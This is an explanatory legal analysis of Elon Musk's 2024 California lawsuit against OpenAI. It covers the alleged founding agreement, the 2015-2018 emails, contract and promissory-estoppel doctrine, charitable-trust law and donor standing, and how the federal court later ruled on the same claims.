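# Musk's 2024 state lawsuit against OpenAI: the founding agreement, donor standing and OpenAI's motion to dismiss

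## The lawsuit and the documents behind it

OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, began in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Its founders included Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX; Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up accelerator Y Combinator; and Greg Brockman, a former chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe. Musk left the board in February 2018. On 29 February 2024 he sued Altman, Brockman and OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court (case number CGC-24-612746), alleging that they had broken a promise to keep OpenAI an open-source nonprofit. He withdrew the suit that June, before the court ruled on its merits, and filed another in federal court in August ("the federal case").

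Musk's *Complaint* (2024) brought every claim against all ten defendants: Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, the nonprofit parent OpenAI, Inc., and seven affiliated companies. Musk did not sue Microsoft, although his main grievance was its dealings with OpenAI.

### How OpenAI came to have a for-profit arm

In March 2019 OpenAI (2019) announced a new company, OpenAI LP. It said it would need to invest billions of dollars in computing and staff, and that no existing legal structure suited it. Investors could earn a return up to a cap, which for the first round was 100 times what they put in. Anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit, whose board kept control. Most of OpenAI's staff moved to the new company.

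Microsoft invested $1 billion that year (Chan, Beaty and O'Brien, 2024, *Sam Altman is ‘perverting’ OpenAI’s mission, Elon Musk claims in lawsuit*). In September 2020 it licensed GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time. Microsoft (2020) called the licence exclusive, but OpenAI (2020) did not use that word in its announcement and told customers they could keep using GPT-3 through its commercial interface. OpenAI also stated on its website that its deals with Microsoft did not cover artificial general intelligence (AGI), and that OpenAI's board would decide when AGI had arrived.

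OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. In November the nonprofit's board fired Altman, then reinstated him four days later under pressure from Microsoft and others. Most of the directors who had removed him resigned.

### The alleged agreement and its breach

Musk gave the name "Founding Agreement" to a bargain that he said he, Altman and Brockman had struck in 2015. In paragraph 24 of the complaint Musk set out two terms. The new laboratory

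(a) would develop AGI as a nonprofit, for humanity's benefit and not for that of a company out to maximise its shareholders' profits; and

(b) would make its technology open-source, "balancing only countervailing safety considerations", and never hold it back for commercial reasons.

He then alleged three breaches, all dated to 2023 or later. He claimed that OpenAI had licensed GPT-4 exclusively to Microsoft, that it had withheld the model's architecture, hardware, training method and amount of computation from the public while charging for its use, and that it had let Microsoft onto the nonprofit's board. The complaint is inconsistent about Microsoft's role on the board. Musk wrote of an "observer seat" in two paragraphs but of a "seat" in others, including the one that lists the breaches. The difference matters because an observer ordinarily attends board meetings without a vote.

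The list does not include the 2019 for-profit arm or the 2020 GPT-3 licence, because Musk treated both as compatible with the Founding Agreement. He accepted that OpenAI had set up the for-profit arm, at least initially, to fund the nonprofit's mission. OpenAI had published a detailed paper on GPT-3 that others could use to build similar models, and the licence gave Microsoft no rights to AGI.

Much of the case therefore depended on whether GPT-4 was AGI. If it was, the licence did not cover it, and OpenAI had given Microsoft what it was supposed to develop for everyone. Musk pointed to GPT-4's exam results, such as a 90th-percentile score on the bar exam, and to a paper in which Microsoft's own researchers wrote that GPT-4 could reasonably count as an early, "yet still incomplete", version of AGI. He described AGI as a machine with intelligence for a wide variety of tasks, like a human's.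 A model could fit that description and still fall well short of the definition he quoted from OpenAI's website, which requires a highly autonomous system that "outperforms humans at most economically valuable work".

### The five claims and the orders sought

Musk made five legal claims from these facts:

1. Breach of contract: the defendants broke the Founding Agreement, for which Musk had given money, research advice and help with recruiting.
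2. Promissory estoppel: the defendants made him promises to draw out his donations, he reasonably relied on those promises to his cost, and the court should enforce them or make the defendants repay him.
3. Breach of fiduciary duty: the defendants owed him a duty to use his contributions for the purposes for which he made them, and used them for profit instead.
4. Unfair competition: the defendants solicited donations from him and others under a false pretence about how they would use the money, which California's Business and Professions Code forbids.
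5. Accounting: only the defendants know where the donations went, along with the technology that the donations paid for, so the court should make them disclose it.

Musk first asked for specific performance, a court order to do what a contract requires. The order would require OpenAI to keep making its research and technology available to the public, and would bar the defendants from using OpenAI, Inc. or its assets for the financial benefit of Altman, Brockman, Microsoft or any other particular person or company. He also asked the court to rule that GPT-4 is AGI and therefore outside Microsoft's licence, and to rule the same for Q*, a system OpenAI was reportedly developing, and for future models. He wanted the defendants to give up the money they had received through the alleged unfair practices and to account for how they had used donations. He also sought damages, including punitive damages,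 and promised to give any damages to charity.

Within a week, OpenAI's lawyers filed *Defendants' Application for Complex Designation* (2024), a request to have a specialist judge manage the case. In it, they denied that any Founding Agreement existed and that OpenAI's technology was AGI. They added that the orders Musk sought would benefit a competitor, since he had started his own AI company, xAI, in 2023.

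The complaint also devotes pages to Musk's role in OpenAI's early life. In it, Musk says he thought of the name, recruited the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and gave more than any other donor in 2016 and 2017. Anupam Chander, a law professor at Georgetown University, told Chan and colleagues that the suit was partly an attempt by Musk "to establish his own place in the history of generative AI". That may be right, but the passages also serve a legal purpose. A contract generally needs consideration, something each side gives in exchange for the other's promise, and Musk presented his money and efforts as his side of the exchange.

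### The documents

Musk attached three exhibits to the complaint (an email exchange from June 2015, OpenAI's certificate of incorporation and its launch announcement) and quoted other emails in the text, but he did not include a signed contract. He argued that these documents "memorialized" the Founding Agreement, meaning they recorded a bargain the founders had already made.

The earliest exhibit is an email that Altman sent Musk on 24 June 2015, about a possible "AI lab". Internal Tech Emails' *Sam Altman emails Elon Musk* reproduces the whole of it. Altman made five numbered points:

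1. The lab would aim to build the first general AI and put it to work for "individual empowerment", with safety as "a first-class requirement".
2. The lab would start with seven to ten people.
3. Five people, Altman and Musk among them, would govern it. Whatever the lab built was to be "owned by the foundation" and to serve "the good of the world", and the five would decide in unclear cases what that meant. Researchers would get a competitive salary plus equity from Y Combinator. There would also be "an ongoing conversation about what work should be open-sourced and what shouldn't".
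4. Altman hoped that Musk would take part beyond governance, perhaps by visiting once a month, or at least by supporting the lab publicly.
5. An open letter on AI regulation that the two had been drafting could wait until the lab was under way.

Musk replied "Agree on all" that night. In the body of the complaint, he quoted the mission and the "good of the world" passage, but not the sentence about deciding what to open-source. The phrase "owned by the foundation" comes from this email, though some press reports attribute it to OpenAI's certificate of incorporation, which does not contain it.

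Musk was less settled on the nonprofit form than his reply suggests. On 20 November 2015 Altman wrote to him that the lab would be a Delaware nonprofit. Musk answered that the structure "doesn't seem optimal" and that it was "probably better to have a standard C corp with a parallel nonprofit" (a C corp is an ordinary company with shareholders). Musk did not mention this exchange in his complaint. OpenAI (2024) published it in December 2024, in a post arguing that he had wanted a for-profit OpenAI all along.

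The two-page certificate of incorporation that created OpenAI, Inc. was filed in Delaware on 8 December 2015. Three of its articles matter for the lawsuit. Article Third makes the corporation a nonprofit with charitable or educational purposes, specifically to fund the research, development and distribution of AI technology. The results "will benefit the public", and OpenAI, Inc. "will seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". The same article rules out organising it "for the private gain of any person". The certificate does not contain the words "artificial general intelligence" or "safety".

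Under Article Fifth, the corporation's property is "irrevocably dedicated" to the purposes in Article Third, and none of its income or assets may benefit a director, an officer or any private person. If the corporation dissolves, any assets left after its debts are paid must go to another charitable body or to a government for a public purpose.

Article Seventh provides only that the corporation "shall not have any members". Members of a nonprofit are roughly like shareholders in a company, people outside the board who can hold votes and other rights. Musk quoted Articles Third and Fifth in his pleading but not Article Seventh, which appears only in the attached copy.

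Only Jonathan Levy signed the certificate, as incorporator and authorised officer; Musk, Altman and Brockman did not. OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), which the nonprofit filed with California's Attorney General, lists Levy as secretary and treasurer, and Musk and Altman as directors. The bylaws filed with that form seem inconsistent with Article Seventh because they provide for members. They make every serving director a member and end that membership as soon as the director leaves the board. On those terms, Musk would have been a member until February 2018.

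OpenAI announced its launch three days after the certificate. The announcement (OpenAI, 2015) described a nonprofit "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" that aimed to build value "for everyone rather than shareholders". OpenAI would strongly encourage its researchers to publish and would share any patents with the world. Musk and Altman were co-chairs. The version on OpenAI's website today differs slightly from the original. It has AI being as broadly and evenly distributed "as possible", whereas the copy that Conn (2015) posted on launch day, in *OpenAI Announced*, has "as is possible safely".

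The last of the main documents is an exchange from 20 September 2017, which Musk presented as a reaffirmation of the Founding Agreement. According to Musk, Brockman and others had suggested turning OpenAI into a for-profit corporation. He told them to "go do something on your own or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit", and said he would stop funding OpenAI until they made "a firm commitment to stay". Altman answered that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" Musk said Brockman and Sutskever also decided to keep the nonprofit and spend the next year raising money for it, but he quoted no message from either.

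The fuller thread that OpenAI released in December 2024 confirms the substance of these quotations, with one small difference in wording. The complaint quotes Musk as objecting to "providing free funding to a startup", but the phrase in OpenAI's version is "providing free funding for you to create a startup".

The setting changes more, because Musk had spent the preceding weeks negotiating over a for-profit OpenAI himself. He had written that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", and on 15 September his wealth manager had registered a corporation to serve as the new structure. Brockman and Sutskever then emailed him that the plan could leave him with absolute control over AGI, and nine minutes later he sent the message he later quoted in court. In a second message, he said this was "not an ultimatum" to accept the earlier terms, which were no longer on offer. OpenAI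 chose which messages to publish while it was Musk's opponent in the federal case, but the emails still show that the nonprofit form was open to negotiation in 2017 and that Musk was one of the people negotiating.

### How much Musk gave

Musk said he contributed more than $44 million between 2016 and September 2020, including over $15 million in 2016, nearly $20 million in 2017, about $3.5 million in 2018 and $3.48 million in 2019. He was therefore still giving after he had left the board and after OpenAI had announced its for-profit arm. His only request to Altman about that arm was to "be explicit that I have no financial interest" in it. He also claimed to have supplied most of the nonprofit's funding in its first several years. In a 5 March post, OpenAI (2024) reported receiving less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. By those figures, he gave about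 a third of the total, which is compatible with his having supplied most of the funding in the early years.

In a January 2026 order in the federal case, published by FindLaw, the court gave a lower figure for Musk's donations, approximately $38 million. This includes $12.7 million for office rent between September 2016 and September 2020, and quarterly payments of $5 million at some point in 2016 and 2017. Those payments cannot have run for all eight quarters, because they alone would then total $40 million. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) also uses $38 million. In the complaint, Musk listed the rent separately, as paid "in addition". If his $44 million excludes the rent, the two counts differ by more than the $6 million between the totals.

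Musk also gave the money indirectly. He first donated through YC.org, a fiscal sponsor that accepted donations for OpenAI until OpenAI received its own tax-exempt status in November 2016. From then on he used donor-advised funds run by Vanguard and Fidelity. A donor to such a fund gives the money to the charity that runs it and can then recommend where it should go, but the charity makes the grant.

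## Whether an unwritten founding agreement could be enforced

A contract can exist without a signed document, so the lack of one among Musk's exhibits did not by itself defeat his first claim. He had to show that the emails, the certificate of incorporation and the parties' behaviour together established a bargain. Failing that, he could try to show that he had reasonably relied on a promise.

### What a contract needs

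California's Civil Code requires a contract to have parties able to contract, their consent, a lawful purpose and consideration. Courts also require terms definite enough to tell what each side had to do. A plaintiff suing for breach must then prove that a contract existed, that he did his part or had an excuse, that the defendant breached, and that harm resulted. The California judge Randy Rhodes (2023) listed these four elements in *Tentative Ruling*, in a dispute between a computer-services firm and a tyre retailer.

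People can make a contract without a single signed document, either orally or through a series of emails. They can also make an implied-in-fact contract, whose existence and terms are shown by their conduct. California requires a signed writing for some agreements, including those that could not possibly be performed within a year, but courts read that requirement narrowly and emails can satisfy it.

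Nilay Patel, editor of the technology site The Verge, went too far in *Elon Musk's legal case against OpenAI is hilariously bad* when he wrote that contracts "need to be written down". His practical point is sounder. The terms of an unwritten contract are very hard to prove, and courts dislike having to work them out for sophisticated parties with a long history of dealing. Dave Hoffman, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, told ABC News's Max Zahn (2024), in *Elon Musk sues OpenAI. Some legal experts cast doubt on the case*, that it is unusual to sue on oral promises from the start of a relationship. Musk's problem was slightly different, because he had plenty of written material but none of it looked like a contract.

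There was also some doubt about which state's law applied. Anat Alon-Beck, who teaches corporate law at Case Western Reserve University, told the technology news site VentureBeat that Delaware law should govern because OpenAI had set up its companies in Delaware. The federal court later applied California law to the contract claims.

### Who agreed, and to what

Musk alleged that he, Altman and Brockman made the Founding Agreement, but only Musk and Altman took part in the earliest exchange attached to the complaint. Musk wrote "Agree on all" in June 2015, before Altman had recruited Brockman, and Altman did not put Brockman in touch with Musk about the project until that November. Brockman then told Musk that he hoped they would enter the field as "a neutral group", and Musk said he would commit funding. Brockman's statement is the closest thing in the complaint to his consent in 2015, but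 it expresses a hope more than a promise.

OpenAI, Inc. did not exist until December. Promises that founders make before forming a company do not bind it unless it later adopts them, for example by knowingly taking the benefit of the deal. Musk could argue that OpenAI, Inc. did this when it accepted his money. That argument is harder to make against the seven affiliates he also sued for breach of contract because, by his own account, six of them date from September 2018 or later, after he had left the board.

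It is also unclear what "Agree on all" committed anyone to. Altman was describing what a lab "would" do, and on open-sourcing Musk agreed only to keep talking. The nonprofit idea had come up a month earlier, when Altman suggested that the technology could belong to the world "via some sort of nonprofit". Musk replied, "Probably worth a conversation," and quoted that answer in his complaint.

The certificate of incorporation has firmer language, but its function is to create the company and fix its purposes. Levy alone signed it, and it contains no promise to Musk. It could still serve as evidence of what the founders had agreed, and Musk used it partly in that way.

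OpenAI's certificate of incorporation is much stronger evidence for the nonprofit term Musk alleges than for the open-source term. Under his version of the agreement, OpenAI could withhold technology only for safety reasons, but the certificate's commitment that it "will seek to" open-source technology "when applicable" allows many other reasons.

Georgetown professor Anupam Chander thought this open-endedness was the central difficulty. In an article with Brooklyn Law School professor Dana Brakman Reiser for ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication, he called the open-source commitment loose and "not particularly demanding". OpenAI could also plausibly say that it had kept its most advanced work secret to stop it falling into the wrong hands. It could cite the millions of people using ChatGPT for free as evidence that it benefited the public. The founding documents did not require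 every activity to benefit the public, and nonprofits may sell things to fund their work. Chander added that unless donors had been willing to give vastly more, OpenAI needed another source of money.

Musk's own pleading made the terms harder to determine. He accepted that the Founding Agreement allowed the for-profit arm and the GPT-3 licence, so a judge would need some way to tell which dealings it permitted. Musk set the limit at AGI, but the certificate does not mention AGI, and Altman's email refers only to "the first general AI", without saying how to recognise it.

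In comments to VentureBeat, James Denaro, a technology lawyer, raised the same problem: "was there an actual agreement, and if so, to do exactly what?" He could not tell whether the founders had ruled out all proprietary products or would have accepted a mix of open and closed technology. He also thought it was unclear how long the understanding was meant to last. Duration became part of OpenAI's defence at the 2026 federal trial, where Altman and OpenAI denied promising to keep OpenAI a nonprofit forever, OPB reported.

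### Payment or gift

Musk's money, advice and recruiting could count as consideration, but only if he gave them in exchange for the promise. Even a large donation is a gift if the donor merely hoped the charity would do good.

In its application of 6 March 2024, OpenAI told the court that Musk had nowhere alleged that his early donations were conditional on a particular business plan. That reading of the complaint is generous to OpenAI, because Musk did allege that he gave "on the condition that OpenAI would remain a non-profit". However, he had no message from before his first donations that set such a condition.

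Musk's payments also look more like gifts than purchases, because he gave up control of the money once it went into a donor-advised fund. OpenAI's 2016 application for tax-exempt status disclosed no agreement with him, according to the *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California issued in January 2026.

Musk himself gave the most damaging evidence against an enforceable contract. Questioned by OpenAI's lawyer at the federal trial, he acknowledged that he had no contract with OpenAI on the terms of his donation, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Says No Contract Dictating His Early Donation to OpenAI* (2026). He had gone by his understanding of the mission and by the corporate charter. "If you make a nonprofit, it's a nonprofit," he said. "What more do you need to know?" That is a sensible attitude for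 a donor, but it means trusting the law to hold a charity to its purpose, which fits a charitable-trust claim much better than a contract claim.

The better argument for a contract is that for several years both sides acted roughly as if the alleged terms were in force. Musk gave money and recruited staff, and OpenAI released its early GPT models and their code. But an ordinary donor and research charity would have behaved in much the same way without a contract, which weakens the argument.

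In March 2018 Altman told Microsoft about plans for a commercial venture, and Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wondered in an email whether the big donors knew. He could not imagine that they had funded an open effort so that OpenAI could build "a closed, for profit thing on its back". The email is good evidence of how the arrangement looked to an outsider at the time, but weaker evidence of a contract, because donors can expect something that nobody has promised them.

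### Promissory estoppel and the 2017 exchange

Musk's second claim, promissory estoppel, does not require an exchange, so he could concede that he had made gifts and still sue. He would need to prove a clear and unambiguous promise, reasonable and foreseeable reliance on it, and harm caused by that reliance.

The 2015 certificate and the "Agree on all" email are no clearer as promises than as contract terms. Musk also could hardly have relied on the launch announcement, since by his own account he had agreed to provide funding in June 2015, six months before it came out, and he had helped to write it. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers (2025) rejected his false-advertising claim in the federal case because of that timing, in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motions to Dismiss*.

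The exchange of September 2017 is better evidence because OpenAI, Inc. existed by then and the people involved were discussing the question at issue. Musk also made further funding depend on "a firm commitment to stay", and Altman replied that he was enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure.

The January 2026 order includes messages that the state complaint does not quote. Brockman told Shivon Zilis, an OpenAI adviser who worked for Musk and later joined OpenAI's board, that he would "like to continue with the non-profit structure". Altman told her he was "great with keeping non-profit". In November, Brockman and Sutskever presented Musk with ways to raise more charitable money. In January 2018, Brockman was still saying that OpenAI would try its best to remain a nonprofit.

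All of this could reasonably have persuaded Musk that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit, at least for a while, but it is less obvious that it amounts to a clear promise. People can be enthusiastic about a structure, want to continue with it and try their best to keep it without promising to keep it. "A firm commitment to stay" is also ambiguous, because Musk may have been asking the others to stay at OpenAI rather than to keep it a nonprofit permanently. Nobody in the exchange mentioned open-sourcing.

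Brockman's private notes from November 2017 support both sides. He wrote that he "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit", because if they became a b-corp (a for-profit company with a stated public purpose) three months later, "then it was a lie". So he distinguished liking the nonprofit from committing to it, and wanted to avoid the commitment. But he also predicted that Musk's story "will correctly be that we weren't honest with him" about still wanting a for-profit. That is close to an admission that Musk had been misled, though it doesn't show that anyone made him a promise.

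Reliance has to come after the promise, but Musk had given over $15 million in 2016 alone. By the court's figures, he gave just under $10 million for office space after leaving the board in February 2018. The stronger evidence of a promise therefore covers the smaller part of his donations.

Musk's continued reliance on the 2017 assurances also became less reasonable over time. Altman sent him draft terms for the for-profit arm in August 2018 and a draft announcement in March 2019, and Musk replied to neither. In Musk's favour, the court found no evidence that Altman had told him the details of the cap on investors' profits or told him that OpenAI had moved "substantially all" of the nonprofit's assets into the new company.

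### The emails OpenAI published in March 2024

Five days after Musk sued, OpenAI published a handful of his old emails. In the exchange most important to the contract claim, Sutskever wrote to Musk in January 2016 that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, and Musk answered "Yup". Sutskever explained in the same email that the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science".

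This is hard to square with a general duty to open-source everything OpenAI made. It matters legally because contracts depend on what people communicate to each other, not on what they privately intend, and Musk communicated his agreement only weeks after OpenAI's launch. Musk could reply that Sutskever was worried about open-sourcing helping someone unscrupulous to build an unsafe AI, and that his own version of the agreement had an exception for safety. On that reading, "Yup" fits the Founding Agreement, and the dispute is about why OpenAI kept GPT-4's design secret. Musk alleged that the reasons were mainly commercial, but only "on information and belief", the phrase lawyers use for things they cannot yet prove.

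Other emails concern funding and corporate structure. In November 2015 Musk urged the founders to announce a $1 billion funding commitment and offered to cover whatever others did not provide, without attaching any condition. In early 2018 he backed a proposal that OpenAI "attach to Tesla as its cash cow". Above the Law (2024), a legal news site, described this as a proposal that OpenAI sell itself to Tesla, which OpenAI refused. Musk probably would not have suggested handing OpenAI to his own company if he believed a binding agreement kept it away from profit-seeking companies. Still, the parties to an agreement can propose changing it, and the federal court noted that Musk had insisted during the restructuring talks that OpenAI remain a "philanthropic endeavor". The emails weaken the case for an open-source term more than the case for a nonprofit one.

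### Sympathy for Musk's complaint

Several of the sceptics thought Musk had a point about OpenAI but had chosen a poor legal claim to make it. Patel called the accusation that OpenAI was an ordinary technology company pretending to be a nonprofit "a pretty good criticism". The technology blog Techdirt said it would not be upset if Musk won, but it did not see how he would.

Denaro gave the most developed version of this view. He thought the suit was "probably a stretch" on the law but saw a "strong policy argument" for it. If a start-up can launch as a charity, collect tax-deductible donations and then move the resulting technology into a for-profit company, others have a strong incentive to do the same. Musk had estimated in his complaint that a donor recovers about 50 cents of each dollar through lower taxes, so backers who fund a start-up through a nonprofit pay about half as much as ordinary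 investors for the same eventual profit. This is a good policy argument, but it concerns the public's money, and a contract claim has to rest on what OpenAI owed Musk.

Some of the criticism also had little bearing on what the founders agreed in 2015. Paul Barrett of New York University told Zahn that OpenAI had presumably hired competent lawyers to make its 2019 restructuring legal. That may well be true, but a lawful restructuring can still break a promise. Barrett also found it hard to take the suit seriously when Musk ran a for-profit rival, which is a fair reason to doubt Musk's motives.

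### What the federal court made of it

Musk pleaded the contract claims again in the federal case. *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gave the first indication of how they might fare. Musk had asked Gonzalez Rogers to stop OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company while the case continued. In her order of 4 March 2025, she reviewed his emails and posts and found it "debatable" whether they amounted to a contract or a charitable trust. She rejected OpenAI's argument that there was no evidence it had solicited Musk's donations subject to the commitments he described, but she also noted evidence that Musk had considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit himself. She considered his chance of success "a toss-up", which was not enough for an injunction.

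Two months later she ruled on whether the contract claims could go ahead at all, and she split them:

| Claim | Ruling on 1 May 2025 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Express contract | Dismissed | Both sides agreed that no single document was a contract, and the judge rejected the argument that emails from 2015 to 2019 added up to one |
| Implied-in-fact contract | Allowed to proceed | Musk had adequately alleged a contract shown by the defendants' conduct, along with his own performance, a breach and harm |
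| Implied duty of good faith | Dismissed, with permission to amend | It rested on the same conduct as the implied-contract claim |

Gonzalez Rogers did not explain why the emails fell short. The most likely reason is that they do not contain the terms Musk wanted to enforce, and an express contract is one "stated in words". The implied contract claim survived because a judge at this stage takes the plaintiff's factual allegations as true, but Musk still had to prove them.

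The court required Musk to choose between the implied-contract claim and a claim for unjust enrichment, and on 9 October 2025 he chose unjust enrichment. That claim depends on whether someone has unfairly kept a benefit at another's expense, so he no longer had to prove the terms of an agreement. Eight days later OpenAI (2025) asked the court to reject this claim as well, arguing among other things that nobody had expected Musk to be compensated for his contributions.

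The judge let the unjust-enrichment claim against OpenAI go to trial but threw out a related claim that Microsoft had interfered with Musk's contract, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *Opinion Allowing Elon Musk's Claims Against OpenAI to Go Forward* (2026) reported. The ruling on Microsoft leaves open whether a contract existed, because Musk also had to prove that Microsoft knew about it and set out to disrupt it. In May 2026 the court dismissed the unjust-enrichment claim because it was filed too late, and the jury did not reach the merits, according to Fortune (2026).

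## Whether a donor can sue a charity over its mission

Musk testified that he had relied on OpenAI being a nonprofit, and the law requires charitable nonprofits to keep to their purposes. This gave him a better starting point than his contract claim did, because that duty does not depend on an agreement with anyone. His obstacle was standing, the right of a particular person to bring a particular claim. California leaves most of the work of enforcing charities' duties to its Attorney General, and donating to a charity, even tens of millions of dollars, does not automatically entitle the donor to sue it.

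### How a charity's purposes bind its property

A charitable trust is a legal duty to use property only for the charitable purpose for which someone gave or dedicated it. It requires property, a charitable purpose, and a person (the settlor) who shows that they intend to create the trust. The settlor need not use the word "trust", so parties can easily dispute whether one exists.

A charity's founding document can define the purposes its assets must serve. The leading California case, *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians & Surgeons*, involved a college of osteopathy, a branch of medicine that emphasizes the muscles and skeleton and manual treatment. In 1961 the college's board took steps to turn it into a conventional medical school. The college's articles of incorporation committed it to osteopathy and it had raised money on that basis, so three of its 26 trustees sued the other 23.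 Traynor (1964), writing for the California Supreme Court, said the college could use its assets only for the purposes for which it had received them, even if another use would be in the public interest.

Under *Holt*, a benefit to the public is no defence if the charity's purpose was something narrower. This weakens one of OpenAI's better answers to Musk, that millions of people use ChatGPT for free. But OpenAI's purpose was not much narrower, since its certificate of incorporation required technology that would benefit the public and required open-sourcing only "when applicable". Whether an AI laboratory has stopped benefiting the public is much harder to judge than whether an osteopathic college has stopped teaching osteopathy. Musk had a stronger argument under the certificate's ban on private gain.

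OpenAI told the federal court in October 2025 that it had amended the certificate in April 2020 to say that its purpose was to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. The amendment also replaced the commitment to seek to open-source its technology with one to seek to "distribute" it. Musk had made nearly all his donations before the amendment, and under Traynor's reasoning it would not have released that money from the earlier purposes.

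Donors can also bind a charity by giving money on stated terms. If the terms create a trust, the charity has a duty that a court can enforce. If they create a conditional gift, the charity owns the money outright but forfeits it if it breaks the condition. Courts prefer to read the terms as creating a trust, because forfeiture is harsh and does little for the people the donor wanted to help.

According to the Restatement (Third) of Trusts, an influential summary of trust law by the American Law Institute, a gift for a charity's general purposes creates no trust, but a gift for a specific purpose, such as medical research, does. California's *Government Code section 12582* similarly defines a trustee to include a corporation that has accepted property for a "particular charitable purpose" as distinct from its general purposes.

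Musk based his fiduciary claim on California's *Business and Professions Code section 17510.8*, under which a charity has a fiduciary relationship with anyone it asks for a donation. When the charity accepts the donation, a charitable trust arises, and the charity must use the money for the "declared charitable purposes" for which it asked. The person who asks for the donation has the same duties, so Musk could bring the claim against Altman and Brockman as well as OpenAI, Inc. The section's wording seems to cover even gifts for general purposes, which would go further than the Restatement.

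However, Section 17510.8 does not specify who may sue. Musk could argue that a duty owed to the donor is worth little if the donor cannot enforce it. The counterargument is that the Legislature described the section as "declarative of existing trust law principles", and existing law did not allow most donors to sue.

### Delaware or California law

OpenAI, Inc. is a Delaware corporation headquartered in California. Courts normally apply the law of the state of incorporation to a corporation's internal affairs, such as relations among its directors, officers and members. OpenAI argued on this basis in the federal case that California's rules about who may sue a charity did not apply to it.

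Gonzalez Rogers rejected the argument in January 2026. The usual rule does not apply when another state has a more significant relationship to the dispute. OpenAI was based in California, had built up its charitable assets there and had allegedly broken its duties there. It had also registered with California's charity registry in August 2017. The answer was less obvious while the state suit was pending. In April 2024 the Bay Area news site Local News Matters suggested that questions about whether OpenAI was keeping to its charter might be for Delaware to decide.

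### Who may enforce a charity's purposes

California's *Government Code section 12598* gives the Attorney General "primary responsibility" for supervising charitable trusts and ensuring that charities follow their articles of incorporation. Under *section 12588*, the office can investigate whether a charity is carrying out its purposes, require people to testify under oath and demand documents. A private plaintiff gets comparable powers only after filing a suit, and usually only if the suit survives the first attempts to dismiss it.

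Some private people may sue as well. The California Legislature's *Corporations Code section 5142* lists who may bring an action over a breach of a charitable trust, and Musk fitted the list badly:

| Who may sue under section 5142 | Musk's position in February 2024 |
|---|---|
| The corporation, or a member suing in its name | Any membership he had ended when he left the board |
| An officer | Not an officer |
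| A director | Left the board in February 2018 |
| A person with a "reversionary, contractual, or property interest" in the assets | Open to argument |
| The Attorney General, or a relator (a private person whom the Attorney General allows to sue in the state's name) | Not a relator |

Anyone on the list other than the Attorney General or a relator must notify the Attorney General, who may join the case. Under section 5142, a court also may not cancel a contract or block its performance unless everyone who made the contract is a party to the suit. Musk did not sue Microsoft in state court, so he could not have used the section there to stop OpenAI from performing its licence agreement with Microsoft.

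Courts had recognised private enforcers before the Legislature wrote this list. In *Holt* the Attorney General argued that only he could sue, and one justice agreed in dissent. Traynor held that the minority trustees could sue too. He reasoned that an Attorney General may not hear about wrongdoing, and may be too busy to act on anything short of serious public harm. Trustees are few and are responsible for the charity, so letting them sue would not expose it to harassment by the general public. He also acknowledged that donors who have given money for a particular charitable purpose have an interest of their own. That remark helps Musk, but no donor was suing in *Holt*, so the court did not have to decide whether one could.

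In the other leading case, the plaintiff was a donor. In 2000 a research foundation gave the UCLA Foundation $1 million to endow a chair in heart and chest surgery. The signed agreement set out who could hold the chair, required yearly accounts, and provided that the money would go to the University of California, San Francisco if UCLA broke the terms. The donor sued in 2003, alleging among other things that UCLA had given the chair to someone unqualified. UCLA responded that only the Attorney General could enforce the gift.

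In *L.B. Research & Education Foundation v. UCLA Foundation* (2005), Justice Vogel of California's Court of Appeal ruled for the donor, mainly on the ground that the agreement was a conditional contract, which the donor could enforce. She added that the result would have been the same if the gift had created a charitable trust, because the Attorney General's powers did not "in this type of case" prevent the donor from suing. Musk needed that second ground because he had no signed gift agreement.

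### Musk as donor, former director and alleged party to conditions

Musk's years on the board did not give him standing to sue. In *Turner v. Victoria* (2023), Debra Turner sued her fellow directors at a charitable foundation, and six months later they did not re-elect her. The California Supreme Court, in an opinion by Chief Justice Guerrero, let her continue the suit, partly because directors accused of wrongdoing could otherwise end a lawsuit by removing the person who brought it. But a director must hold office on the day of filing, and Musk had resigned six years before he sued.

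As a donor, Musk had no right to get his money back. OpenAI's certificate of incorporation sends any leftover assets to another charity or to a government, and OpenAI said in its October 2025 motion that Musk conceded the point. He could claim a contractual interest only by proving the Founding Agreement, in which case he could sue for breach of contract anyway.

This left the possibility that he had attached conditions to his gifts. Musk testified in the federal case that he had attached two conditions, that OpenAI be open-source and that it remain a nonprofit. He had weaker evidence than the donor in *L.B. Research*, who had a signed document with detailed terms and a named recipient for the money if UCLA broke them. Musk had emails about the mission and the certificate. OpenAI also pointed out that its tax filings and audited accounts reported no restricted donations. Those records carry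 some weight because OpenAI prepared them long before the dispute, although a charity can fail to record a restriction that exists.

### The argument that Musk was the wrong plaintiff

Brakman Reiser wrote in March 2024 that Musk's claim "may or may not be right" but that he was "surely the wrong person to bring it". In her account, donors cannot sue a nonprofit's leaders as shareholders can sue a company's, though people used to ordinary companies tend to assume they can. The money stops being theirs once they give it, and they must rely on the charity's directors and the Attorney General. A donor can reserve a right to sue in a gift agreement, but that right would cover only the use of the gift, not whether the charity was following its overall mission.

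She thinks these limits protect charities. Many charities have divisive missions, and if any donor could sue, opponents could drain their funds with nuisance suits. Such suits would make good directors harder to recruit, and competitors could use them to extract value from a charity. She does not name xAI, but Musk is an obvious example of this last danger because his company competes with OpenAI.

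Brakman Reiser thought OpenAI's leaders might have gone too far in commercialising its technology, and that the Attorney General should act if they had. But she worried that nobody would. Attorneys general are short of money, and this case meant confronting a huge industry and possibly several angry billionaires. If the attorney general does not act and the law bars everyone else from suing, a charity can misuse billions of dollars without being held to account.

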